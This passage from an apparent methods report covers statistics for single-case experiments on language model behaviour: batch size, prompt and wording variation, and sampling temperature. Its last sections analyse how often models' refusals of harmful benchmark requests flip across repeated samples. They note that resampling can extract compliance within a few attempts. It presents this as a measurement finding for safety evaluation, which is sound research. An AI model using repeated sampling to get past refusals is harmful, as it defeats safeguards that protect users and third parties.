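Pustejovsky acknowledges that his results depend on how well the renewal process imitates real behaviour, for which there was little empirical data, and he calls for a check against published studies. He also kept the underlying rate constant within each phase, so all the scatter came from observing for a limited time. This simplification makes people look more like language models than they are, because a real child's underlying rate also varies from day to day. Longer sessions show that variation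 more clearly and cannot average it away.

Suppose a child's true rate varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Even if the observer watched each session for an unlimited time, a change in the average rate from 10% to 12% would give a NAP of only about 56%, while a change from 20% to 50% would give 98%. The two-point change gives a low NAP because it is small relative to the child's variation between sessions, which longer observation doesn't reduce.

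A model with fixed weights, answering freshly drawn prompts in stateless calls, does not vary from day to day. Its batch rates scatter only because each batch is a limited sample, so larger batches can bring the scatter as close to zero as desired. The range of k is also wider. Pustejovsky's longest sessions are four times as long as the shortest, which halves the scatter, and every extra minute takes an observer's time. Going from one completion to a thousand divides the scatter by 32 and takes computing time. Someone who treats NAP as the size of an effect can therefore get a larger effect by using larger batches, at an expense that is negligible for most research budgets.

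### What session totals conceal

Behaviour analysts have also asked how much information is lost when a session's data are pooled into one total. Fahmie and Hanley (2008), in *Progressing toward data intimacy*, recall that cumulative, moment-to-moment records once dominated their field and that graphs of larger units had since become common. They describe a continuum from "distant" displays, such as one value per condition, to "intimate" ones that follow the behaviour within a session, and review studies in which the closer view improved the visual analysis.

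Much of the direct evidence concerns *functional analysis*, in which a clinician exposes someone to several test conditions to find out what maintains a problem behaviour, such as attention or escape from a task. Sometimes the behaviour is about equally frequent in every condition, so the session totals don't show what maintains it. Minute-by-minute graphs had already helped to clarify such cases before Roane, Lerman and colleagues used them in *Within-Session Patterns of Responding during Functional Analyses*.

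However, graphing data in finer detail does not make up for having too little of it. In *Correspondence between outcomes of brief and extended functional analyses*, Kahng and Iwata (1999) compared 50 complete analyses of self-injury, 35 of which showed a clear pattern, with two shorter versions. The brief version used only the first session in each condition, and the other graphed those same sessions minute by minute. The brief version matched the full analysis in 66% of cases and the minute-by-minute version in 68%. The finer graphs changed the kind of error more than the number of errors. The brief version tended to indicate a cause, rightly or wrongly, whereas the minute-by-minute version tended to indicate none.

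The nearest thing to an experiment on k with human subjects is Wallace and Iwata (1999), *Effects of session duration on functional analysis outcomes*. They took data from 46 people's 15-minute sessions and made two more sets by deleting the last 5 or 10 minutes of every session. Graduate students who did not know the session length interpreted all 138 graphs. The 10-minute graphs always led to the same conclusions as the 15-minute ones. The 5-minute graphs led to different conclusions in three cases, and in all three the behaviour had become more frequent late in the session. *A Comparison of Brief and Extended Session Duration Functional Analyses* (2021) reports separate analyses with 5-minute and 10-minute sessions for five people with autism, and both lengths identified the same function for each person.

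These results don't contradict Pustejovsky, because the readers only had to say which condition produced the behaviour, not how large the difference was. A difference that is plain in 15 minutes is often plain in five. Likewise, an experimenter who only wants to know whether an added sentence makes a model ask more questions can reach the same answer with a range of batch sizes, if the change is big. If the experimenter uses NAP to measure how big the change is, the result depends much more on k.

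*Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, a recent study, examined both session totals and behaviour within sessions. It tracked the share of each session that participants spent on the side of a room where a therapist offered social interaction. For one participant, Arthur, the share rose to about 70% when the therapist began to offer interactions he liked, then returned to its baseline of about 50%. NAP for the session totals was 0.5, which indicates no effect. Within sessions, however, Arthur had become slightly more likely to approach after the therapist moved, and less likely to switch sides to avoid the therapist. A slight change in one participant is weak evidence, but it shows how a session total can stay the same while the behaviours that make it up change.

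When a model answers stateless calls, the order of completions within a batch carries no information. The first and the fiftieth come from the same distribution, so a minute-by-minute graph would show only noise. Separating the results by prompt is more useful, because the batch rate of 50% in phase B of the invented example hides the split between complete and incomplete requests. An experimenter who plots batches should therefore keep every completion together with its prompt.

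### Choosing k before the experiment

If k determines what counts as "large", the experimenter can set it so that the label means something. The place to start is the smallest change that would matter in practice. Suppose that, from a baseline of 20%, the experimenter would not keep an extra sentence in the prompt for less than a rise to 30%. The formula for k, with a NAP of 93%, gives

k = 1.476² × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 81.

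With batches of 81, a rise to 22% gives a NAP of about 62%, which is "weak". A rise to 30% just reaches "large", and the rise to 50% in the example is far beyond that threshold. If the experimenter writes down k and the reason for it before collecting data, regrouping the results later to get a better label will visibly depart from the plan.

The rule works only for the baseline it was designed for. At k = 81, a rise from 45% to 55% has a NAP of about 90%, while a rise from 2% to 12% has a NAP of about 99%, because batch rates vary most near 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. So a fixed k doesn't make NAP comparable between behaviours with different baselines. The experimenter also has to choose the number of points per phase separately, because more points guard against lucky orderings and larger batches do not.

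### Reporting the change in rate

An even simpler remedy is to print the rates next to the overlap, along with k and the number of points. From "From 20% to 50%, NAP 92% with ten batches of ten", a reader can see how much the behaviour changed and how cleanly the plotted points separated. "From 10% to 12%, NAP 93% with five batches of 1,070" shows a similar separation for a much smaller change. The change in rate does not depend on k, because the average of equal batches is the rate over all their completions, however the experimenter groups them. It also meets the requirement in *Small is Beautiful 2023 Pustejovsky keynote* (Pustejovsky, 2023) that any effect size describe an effect in a way that makes sense beyond the original study.

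The log response ratio also does not depend on k, and it expresses the change as a proportion. For 20% to 50% it is ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2), or 0.92, meaning the rate is 2.5 times as high. For 10% to 12% it is 0.18, an increase of 20%. The simple version is biased when data are scarce, but Pustejovsky found that a standard correction removed nearly all of the bias. In one of his least favourable conditions, the behaviour halved, so the true value was −0.69. Depending on phase length, the average estimate was between −0.80 and −0.67 without the correction and between −0.70 and −0.67 with it.

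His supplement also applies several indices to a real study by DiCarlo, Reid and Stricklin, who let three young children with disabilities choose among their favourite toys. Each point is the percentage of 15-second intervals in which the child played unprompted during a 10-minute session, so it summarises 40 yes-or-no observations.

| Child | Level in A | Level in B | PND | NAP | Proportional increase |
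|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 8.5% | 14.8% | 0% | 75% | 73% |
| Vai | 48.9% | 51.3% | 0% | 51% | 5% |
| Sam | 41.5% | 78.8% | 50% | 93.5% | 90% |

Amy and Sam have similar values in the last column, but Sam gained 37 percentage points and Amy gained six. Whether Amy's result is impressive depends on how much six more points of play matter to a child who hardly played before. The log response ratio doesn't measure that, and it makes changes in rare behaviour look big.

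For a language model, it is sometimes right to emphasize relative change. If a safeguard cuts the share of completions that leak a password from 2% to 0.2%, the difference is only 1.8 percentage points, but the safeguard has prevented nine in ten leaks. If the share of completions that ask a clarifying question rises from 1% to 2%, the rate has doubled, but hardly any user would notice.

The ratio has two further drawbacks for batch rates. First, it depends on which outcome the experimenter counts. A rise from 20% to 50% in completions with a question gives a ratio of 0.92, while the same change counted as a fall from 80% to 50% in completions without one gives −0.47. Second, the ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero. With only ten completions in phase A and a true rate of 20%, that happens in about 11% of experiments. It happens every time on the five complete requests in the example,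 where the model never asks a question in either phase. The two rates have neither problem, so they belong in the report whichever ratio or overlap index accompanies them, ideally with a confidence interval to show how precisely the completions estimate them.

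## Per-prompt rates and the choice of prompts

The formula linking batch size to NAP assumed a freshly drawn prompt for every completion, but most experimenters write a set of prompts, send each one several times and reuse the whole set for every point on the graph. Reusing the set makes the points scatter less, but the results then provide little evidence about prompts outside it.

### Two sources of scatter in a batch rate

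Suppose each batch contains J prompts with n completions to each, so the batch size k is J × n. If the experimenter draws new prompts at random for every batch, then

variance of a batch rate = (variance of the per-prompt rates) ÷ J + (mean of p(1 − p)) ÷ (J × n),

where p is the true rate for a prompt. The first term is prompt variation, which arises because one batch may happen to contain more prompts that invite the behaviour than another. The second term is sampling variation. More completions per prompt reduce only the sampling variation, while more prompts reduce both.

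In the baseline of the invented example, the variance of the rates is 0.04 and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.12, as in the split for single completions. With ten completions to each of ten prompts, the two terms are 0.004 and 0.0012, so the standard deviation of a batch rate is √0.0052, or 7.2 percentage points. If every point uses the same ten prompts, differences between the prompts shift all the points equally. The first term then adds no variation between points, and the standard deviation falls to √0.0012, or 3.5 percentage points.

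The next table extends the invented example to a large pool of prompts. Half are complete requests and half are incomplete, with the same rates as before. Each point summarises 100 completions.

| Prompts behind each point | Standard deviation in A | Standard deviation in B | NAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten every time, 10 completions each | 3.5 points | 0 | over 99.9% |
| Ten fresh prompts, 10 completions each | 7.2 points | 15.8 points | 96% |
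| Twenty fresh prompts, 5 completions each | 5.7 points | 11.2 points | 99% |
| One hundred fresh prompts, 1 completion each | 4.0 points | 5.0 points | over 99.9% |

Sampling unlimited completions to ten fresh prompts would raise NAP only from 95.8% to 96.1%. In phase B every prompt has a rate of 0% or 100%, so repeating a prompt adds no information. The B points scatter because some batches contain three incomplete requests and others seven. An experimenter who knows about the two types of prompt can draw five of each for every batch, which reduces the scatter to that of the fixed set. Real prompts also differ within types, so some variation between prompts would normally remain.

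For a given number of completions, the scatter is smallest when each completion uses a new prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same when estimating accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the same budget on new questions first, then on new wordings once the questions ran out. But a single completion reveals almost nothing about its prompt's rate, so the experimenter learns the average rate but not which prompts raise or lower it.

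### These prompts or prompts of this kind

The tidy graph from a fixed set of prompts is accurate for that set, and sometimes that is enough. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance. Similarly, a company's product might send a model the same ten requests all day. Usually, though, the ten prompts are meant to represent requests that people have not yet written.

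Suppose the experimenter had written eight incomplete requests and two complete ones. The baseline points would all lie near 32% and the B points at 80%, a rise of 48 percentage points instead of 30. The phases would separate just as clearly, and the graph would not show that another set of prompts would have produced a different result. Wang makes the same objection to training curves that reuse one set of questions at every step.

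The two claims have confidence intervals of very different widths. With five points per phase and 100 completions per point, the 95% interval for the rise on the original ten prompts is 30 points plus or minus about 3. For prompts of this kind in general, the interval is 30 plus or minus about 23, because it is based on only ten changes, five of zero and five of 60 points. Collecting more points from the same prompts narrows the first interval but hardly affects the second.

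As Messing explains, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these two targets benchmark accuracy, which concerns the given questions, and generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of questions, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The choice of target can change whether two models appear to differ. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computing tasks, shows intervals that count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and these do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also counted variation between tasks and between the programs that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

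In psychology, the fixed-effect fallacy is treating a sample of test materials as if it were the whole population. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) apply the term to studies that use a single completion to represent a prompt. It applies equally to studies that use ten prompts to represent all requests, which is another form of pseudoreplication.

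Even the wider interval assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the kind being studied. Ten requests invented by an experimenter are probably clearer, shorter and more alike than what users type, and no formula corrects for that. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that includes no coded hate speech, so its results would be precise but incomplete.

### Pairing the phases by prompt

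Fresh prompts need not differ between the phases. If the first batch in A and the first batch in B use the same ten prompts, the second batches another ten, and so on, the luck of the draw partly cancels out when the experimenter compares matching batches. The variance of the change in per-prompt rates is

variance of the change = variance in A + variance in B − 2 × covariance.

In the invented example, this variance is 0.04 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.09. If the prompts for A and B were drawn separately, the covariance would be zero and the variance would be 0.29. With sampling variation included, the standard deviation of the difference between an A point and its matching B point is 10 percentage points with shared prompts and 17 with separate ones. NAP cannot benefit from shared prompts because it does not use the matching between A and B points.

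Wang measured the benefit by comparing two models on the same questions, which uses the same arithmetic as comparing two phases. Wang calls prompt variation "data noise" and sampling variation "prediction noise". The results below are for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and a model that solves half of them. "Paired" means the analysis matches the models' results question by question, and "averaged" means it uses the mean of many completions per question.

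| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one completion | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one completion | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes the noise from question difficulty that both models share, and averaging removes the noise from random variation between completions. Using only one leaves the other source of noise in place, so the large gain requires both.

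On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 completions per question from each model. In paired comparisons, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error due to sampling. Models with similar overall scores tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which Wang attributes to similar training data and methods. Wang expects larger gains in controlled experiments between similar models. Two phases of one model that differ by a sentence should be even more alike.

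That expectation can fail if the intervention's effect varies widely between prompts. In the invented example, the change has similar variance between prompts (0.09) and from sampling (0.12). Ten completions per prompt reduce the sampling variance to 0.012, and after that only adding prompts makes the estimate much more precise. Wang's data also all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so it remains an open question whether behaviours such as asking questions follow the same pattern.

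Measuring prompt variation requires allowing for the noise in each per-prompt rate. With only two completions per prompt, the observed rates in the invented baseline would have an expected variance of 0.04 + 0.12 ÷ 2 = 0.10, two and a half times the true value. Wang corrects for this by averaging p(1 − p) over the prompts' observed rates, dividing by n − 1 and subtracting the result from the observed variance. In a trial with five completions per question on MATH500, the uncorrected estimate of the paired data variance was off by about 70%. Even 2,000 questions did not help, because the error is a bias, which adding questions does not reduce.

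### Each prompt as one value in a phase

The experimenter can plot each per-prompt rate as its own point instead of pooling the prompts. The invented example then has ten points per phase.

These points have no natural order, so a slope within a phase reflects only how the experimenter listed the prompts. Listing the complete requests first would give both phases a steep upward trend, and listing them last would reverse it. Immediacy is just as meaningless, because the "last three" baseline points are only the last three prompts on the list.

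NAP does not depend on the order, but it compares points from different prompts. The five B points at 100% are higher than the A point in 50 of the 100 pairs. The five at 0% tie in 25 pairs and are lower in the 25 where the A point is an incomplete request. NAP is therefore (50 + 12.5) ÷ 100, or 62.5%, which is "weak", and more completions will not raise it. The intervention did not lower the rate for any prompt, but a quarter of the pairs count against it because they compare different requests, such as a unit conversion in B with a speech in A.

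Comparing each prompt with itself is fairer. The rate rises for five prompts, stays the same for five and falls for none. If rises and falls were equally likely, all five changes would be rises in about one in 32 experiments. This is the sign test for paired data, and Wang shows that it gives nearly the same answer as the variance formulas when there are enough questions.

A graph of per-prompt rates therefore displays prompt variation well, but it is a poor way to apply single-case criteria. A line joining the two values for each prompt would show the change better than two separate series of points.

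### Each prompt as its own series

The second option treats each prompt like a participant in a multiple baseline design. The experimenter plots a separate AB series for each prompt, and each point is the rate over, say, ten new completions. The added sentence might begin at the sixth point for the first prompt, at the seventh for the second, and so on.

This design suits stateless calls well because a sentence added to one prompt cannot affect completions to another. In human studies, by contrast, a pupil who learns to add fractions may also improve at subtracting them before the lessons on subtraction begin, which spoils the comparison between the series. Staggered starts also help detect outside events. If a provider replaces the model behind a service without notice, every series may shift on the same day, whether or not its phase B has begun.

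In the invented example, the five incomplete requests have baseline points scattered around 40%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and B points at 100%. Each of these series has a NAP of almost exactly 100%. The five complete requests stay at 0% throughout, so all their pairs tie and their NAP is 50%. The average over the ten series is 75%, but no single series has a NAP near that. A reviewer who expects every series to change would count the five complete requests against the intervention, even though asking a clarifying question would be a mistake on those requests. The experimenter should say beforehand for which prompts the rate ought to change.

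Ten series from one model repeat the demonstration across prompts, which supports the claim that the effect is not peculiar to one request. They do not show that another model would respond the same way, so they do not count as ten cases.

An average can hide prompts whose rates do not change or even change in the wrong direction. The invented patterns below all have the same overall rates.

| Pattern | Rates in A | Rates in B | Prompts that rise / stay / fall |
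|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform change | ten at 20% | ten at 50% | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| The example | five at 0%, five at 40% | five at 0%, five at 100% | 5 / 5 / 0 |
| Partial reversal | eight at 10%, two at 60% | eight at 60%, two at 10% | 8 / 0 / 2 |

All three patterns average 20% in A and 50% in B. With ten completions per prompt in every batch and the same prompts throughout, each pattern gives a NAP above 99.9%, so a graph of batch rates would make all three look like a complete success. In the third pattern, however, the added sentence makes the model stop asking questions on two prompts where it used to ask most often. If those two prompts are requests for medical advice, the average is the wrong basis for deciding whether to add the sentence.

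Separate series reveal such prompts but also produce false alarms. If a prompt has a true rate of 40% in both phases and each phase has ten completions, its observed rate will drop by 30 percentage points or more in about 13% of experiments. An experimenter who inspects ten prompts should therefore expect an occasional reversal by luck, and should resend any suspicious prompt many times before drawing conclusions from it.

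### How much wording matters

A prompt's rate depends on the request and also on how the experimenter phrases and formats it. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied small changes to six sets of multiple-choice questions without altering the correct answers. Some changes affected individual words, through typos or odd spacing. Others padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added irrelevant context such as a persona, or paraphrased the question. For each type of change, the table gives the largest drop in accuracy, averaged over the six sets, for four models released in 2024 and 2025.

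| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These results are for the most harmful change of each type, so a typical change has a smaller effect. Even so, a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Paraphrases were the least harmful overall, possibly because another language model wrote them and standardised the language.

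Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in answer correctness by source. Wording accounted for roughly half of it in most open-weight models and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. But they ran each version only once, so these shares include sampling variation, and they describe the shares as upper bounds. Sampling variation can be large. A model that asks a clarifying question in 40% of completions will behave differently on two identical requests 48% of the time, and a study with one completion per wording would attribute the difference to wording.

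Haase and colleagues avoided this problem by giving 12 models the same ten prompts, all asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and drawing 100 completions per prompt from each model. An automated scorer rated the ideas for originality. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality and the choice of model 41%. Another 12% came from models responding differently to particular prompts, and 11% from repeated sampling. The prompt explained only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, and sampling 34%.

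A single-case experimenter studies one model, so differences between models don't contribute to the variance. The prompt and its interaction with the model account for about 82% of the remaining variance in these data for originality and 31% for the number of ideas. The same ten prompts would thus be a major source of scatter in originality but a minor one in the number of ideas.

However, most of that effect came from prompts with different instructions, such as one telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Synonyms, reordered information and typos left originality about the same as with the basic prompt, but a ban on titles and colons unintentionally reduced the number of ideas. The effect of the prompt also varied by model. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the twelve models with the creative persona and as low as eleventh with other prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro always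 came first or second. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that a change of wording that has little effect on one model will have little effect on another.

The share of variance due to prompt wording depends heavily on which wordings the experimenter includes. In Messing's MMLU results, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and the output limit cut off many of the answers. Messing excluded this wording, but including it and scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. A fault in the scoring can therefore be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

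The shares from these papers also measure different things. Romanou and colleagues calculate them from one model's individual answers, Haase and colleagues from the individual responses of twelve models, and Messing from an average over many questions, which cancels out much of the noise. A figure of 50% in one paper therefore doesn't contradict a figure of 2.7% in another. Changes in percentage points are easier to compare, and an experimenter can use them directly to judge how large an effect must be before wording can no longer explain it.

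When a judge scores the completions, the choice of judge can matter more than the wording of its instructions. Messing had three models judge responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 44% of the variance of the average, and disagreements over particular responses made up another 17%. The wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself, although differences in how the judges reacted to the same wording added 12%. The same judge with the same instructions should therefore score both phases.

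### A result that did not survive relabelling

Wording can also overturn a published conclusion. Takemoto gave language models dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The models had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", and he interpreted their choices as moral preferences, such as a preference for saving the larger group. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the study on Llama 2 7B with 50,000 scenarios and got almost identical results. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the preferences reversed.

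With the new labels, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. This label bias looked like a set of moral preferences because the scenarios were unbalanced. The option that saved more people was "Case 1" in 6,256 scenarios and "Case 2" in 2,086, so a model that favoured one label seemed to have a preference about how many people were saved. After balancing the options, Oh and Demberg found that several models showed no clear preference on some dimensions, and they concluded that the earlier findings "cannot be upheld".

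They also counted how often a model changed its answer when they reformatted the same dilemma. For Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four models in this test, swapping the labels changed 37% of the answers, swapping the order of the scenarios changed 19%, and using different separators changed about 11%. Only 12.6% of the dilemmas got the same answer in all 16 formats.

Some of these changes would have occurred without any rewording, because the models sampled their answers. For a choice between two options, sampling alone can change at most half the answers on average. Llama 2 changed 97% of its answers in one format, so the format must be responsible, but sampling might explain much of the 11% for separators. Agreement across 16 formats is also a strict requirement, because an answer with only a 5% chance of changing in each of the 15 new formats would stay the same in all of them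 less than half the time.

Some preferences remained. Llama 3.1 70B was fairly consistent in saving more lives and in saving people over pets, and the models were highly accurate in every format when the choice was between killing people and sparing them. Format seems to matter most when a model has no strong tendency either way, and temperature can also make a large difference in those cases. In the invented example, the 40% rate for incomplete requests is more sensitive to temperature than the zero rate for unit conversions.

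### Rewording within a phase and between phases

An experimenter can deliberately use several wordings. Suppose also that rephrasing all ten requests shifts the baseline rate with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If every data point uses a new wording, this adds 0.0025 to the variance, and the baseline's standard deviation grows from 3.5 to 6.1 percentage points. NAP may fall, but the experimenter learns whether the effect is distinguishable from the variation that wording causes.

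If all the data points in the A phases use one wording and all those in the B phases use another, the scatter stays at 3.5 points, but the difference due to wording becomes part of the apparent effect. This difference would typically be about 7 points, since each phase has its own shift. Sampling more completions reduces the scatter but not this error. Withdrawing the intervention doesn't help either, because in an ABAB design the wording changes whenever the intervention does and can produce all three of the required changes.

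The same thing happens when the phases use different prompts. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how consistently models extract the structure of a prompt when they receive the same request repeatedly. The score fell from 0.96 to 0.70 between two versions of the MiniMax model, but the two versions had completed largely different prompts. Both scored a perfect 1.00 on the only two prompts they shared.

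A larger sample can make such an error more misleading. Messing used models to judge 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. The aim was to estimate the average result across three judge models and five wordings of their instructions. Confidence intervals based on one judge and one wording were reasonably reliable with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained that average only 78% of the time instead of 95%, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

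The remedy is to use every wording in both phases, so that each wording's effect on the level cancels out when the experimenter compares the phases. In the invented example, the added sentence invites questions but also changes the length and ending of every prompt. Adding a neutral sentence of similar length in phase A, such as a remark that the task is for a Tuesday, would separate the effect of the invitation from the effect of adding any sentence. To claim that inviting questions works, and not just this particular sentence, the experimenter should include several differently worded invitations in phase B.

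## Sampling temperature and the size of the apparent effect

The same prompts, wordings and intervention can produce a different effect at a different temperature. Before each draw, the model gives a score to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and the sampling software turns the scores into probabilities. With scores s₁, s₂ and so on, and temperature T, the probability of token i is

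pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) ÷ [exp(s₁/T) + exp(s₂/T) + …].

At T = 1, the software uses the scores unchanged. Dividing them by a smaller T widens the gaps between them, so the highest-scoring token gets a larger share of the probability. As T approaches 0, the software picks that token almost every time.

### Two invented interventions

Suppose the model has only two possible responses, asking a clarifying question or answering straight away. Let d be the score for asking minus the score for answering. The formula then reduces to

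p = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)),

where p is the rate of clarifying questions. If d is zero, the rate is 50% at every temperature. Otherwise, lowering the temperature pushes the rate towards 100% when d is positive and towards 0% when it is negative.

The table compares two invented interventions. The first moves d from −0.4 to +0.4, and the second from −2 to −1. The NAP values are for single completions.

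| Temperature | First intervention, A → B | NAP | Second intervention, A → B | NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% → 60% | 60% | 12% → 27% | 57% |
| 0.7 | 36% → 64% | 64% | 5% → 19% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 21% → 79% | 79% | 0.1% → 3% | 52% |
| Near 0 | 0% → 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% | 50% |

By the usual bands for NAP, the first intervention's effect is "weak" at T = 1, "medium" at T = 0.3 and the maximum possible near T = 0. The second intervention changes the score difference by more (1.0 against 0.8), but its effect vanishes near T = 0. At very low temperatures, the measured effect depends only on whether the intervention changes the sign of d.

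Switching to a ratio does not remove the dependence on temperature. When the temperature falls from 1 to 0.3, the second intervention's NAP drops, but the ratio of the rate in phase B to the rate in phase A rises from 2.3 to 27. The log response ratio, which batch size does not affect, rises from 0.8 to 3.3.

Temperature also changes the scatter, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its rate. Near T = 0 both baselines are flat at zero, although at T = 1 the model asks a question in 40% of completions in one baseline and 12% in the other. A flat baseline at low temperature therefore shows only that another response scores higher than asking a question. The margin could be 10 or 0.01, and if it is 0.01, a very small change in the scores would turn every zero into a one.

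In the report's main invented example, the incomplete requests have a baseline rate of 40%, which gives a d of about −0.4 if it was measured at T = 1. Their rate would fall to 21% at T = 0.3 and to zero near T = 0. The complete requests would stay at 0% and the B rates would not change, so the overall rate would rise from 10% at baseline to 50% in B at T = 0.3, and from 0% to 50% near T = 0. NAP for single completions would increase from 65% at T = 1 to 70% at T = 0.3 and 75% near T = 0, and its label would change from "weak" to "medium", even though the added sentence and the weights stayed the same. The formula has to be applied to each prompt separately, because applying it to the overall baseline of 20% would predict 1% at T = 0.3 instead of 10%.

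### Where the two-response formula breaks down

A real completion contains many sampled tokens, often hundreds, and each depends on the tokens before it. The formula works best when one early token determines the outcome, as with a "yes" or "no". A clarifying question can begin in many ways, and temperature changes the probability of each opening separately.

Suppose that at T = 1 a response can begin with one of four tokens. Three lead to a question and have a probability of 20% each, and the fourth leads to a direct answer and has a probability of 40%. The model therefore asks a question 60% of the time. At T = 0.3 this rate falls to 23%, because lowering the temperature favours the most likely token, which starts a direct answer. Near T = 0 the model almost never asks. The two-response formula wrongly predicts that the rate will rise to about 79% at T = 0.3.

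Later tokens can also undo an early choice, as when a model starts to answer and then stops to ask what the speech is for. At high temperatures, unlikely tokens may accumulate until the text no longer makes sense, and a scorer may count it as neither a question nor an answer.

An experimenter can check whether the formula fits by measuring the rate at two or more temperatures and calculating d = T × ln[p/(1 − p)] for each. If the values of d for a prompt differ by more than sampling variation can explain, the behaviour is not determined by a single choice, and the rate at one temperature will not predict the rate at another.

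### Refusals at four temperatures

The most detailed test of how temperature affects a yes-or-no behaviour looked at refusals. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no added text designed to trick the models. Each model answered every request at four temperatures, with five seeds per temperature, for a total of 70,080 responses. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each response refused, partly complied or complied.

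Larsen counts a request as a *flip* if its five responses at a given temperature do not all receive the same label. The table shows the share of requests that flipped at each temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 9.9% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 12.6% | 18.4% |

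The average flip rate rose from 7.8% to 19.4%. The rates at T = 0 are above zero partly because identical requests can produce different text even at that temperature. Across all 20 responses, 18% to 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model.

Flip rates can make models look more erratic than they are. A request with a 5% chance of an unusual label on each response will flip in about 23% of sets of five, and more often in larger sets. Larsen's other measure, the share of responses with the most common label, averaged 97.7% at T = 0 and 94.2% at T = 1. Most requests therefore got nearly the same treatment every time, and a minority produced most of the variation. In an exploratory analysis, the most common label covered less than 80% of responses for 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. These categories are rough because Larsen sorted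 the requests by keyword after the fact.

Partial compliance accounts for many of the flips. When Larsen labelled responses as compliance, partial compliance or refusal, 24.9% of requests flipped, averaged over the models. The figure dropped to 17.8% when he counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

The overall rate of full compliance was lowest at T = 1 (3.0%). The two-response formula predicts the opposite, since a higher temperature should make a rare response more common. Larsen suggests that some responses at T = 1 were too incoherent to help with the request.

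### One response against the majority

Larsen also asked how often a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of all five responses at the same temperature, this time with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

| Responses used | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

He recommends one response per request at T = 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher temperatures. When he pooled all four temperatures, one response matched the majority of 20 responses in 92.5% of cases, and ten matched it in 97.8%.

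These figures make small samples look more reliable than they are, because the majority includes the responses being tested. If a model refused half the time and complied the other half, a single response would still match the majority of its own set of five about 69% of the time, even though the model has no true majority response. The agreement rate for one response also equals the average share of the most common label, so it adds no independent evidence of stability.

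The majority label can also be the wrong thing to measure. A model that complies with a harmful request in two of five responses is labelled as refusing, though most users would consider that request unsafe. A per-prompt compliance rate of 40% keeps this information. In Larsen's data, the model complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 model-request pairs. For half of these, he estimated that getting compliance by repeating the request would take two attempts or fewer on average.

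*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful responses at every temperature tested and states that three or fewer samples at a cautious setting do not rule out failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models that score similarly high on a few samples can differ more in failure rate under repeated sampling.

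### Noise from the automated judge

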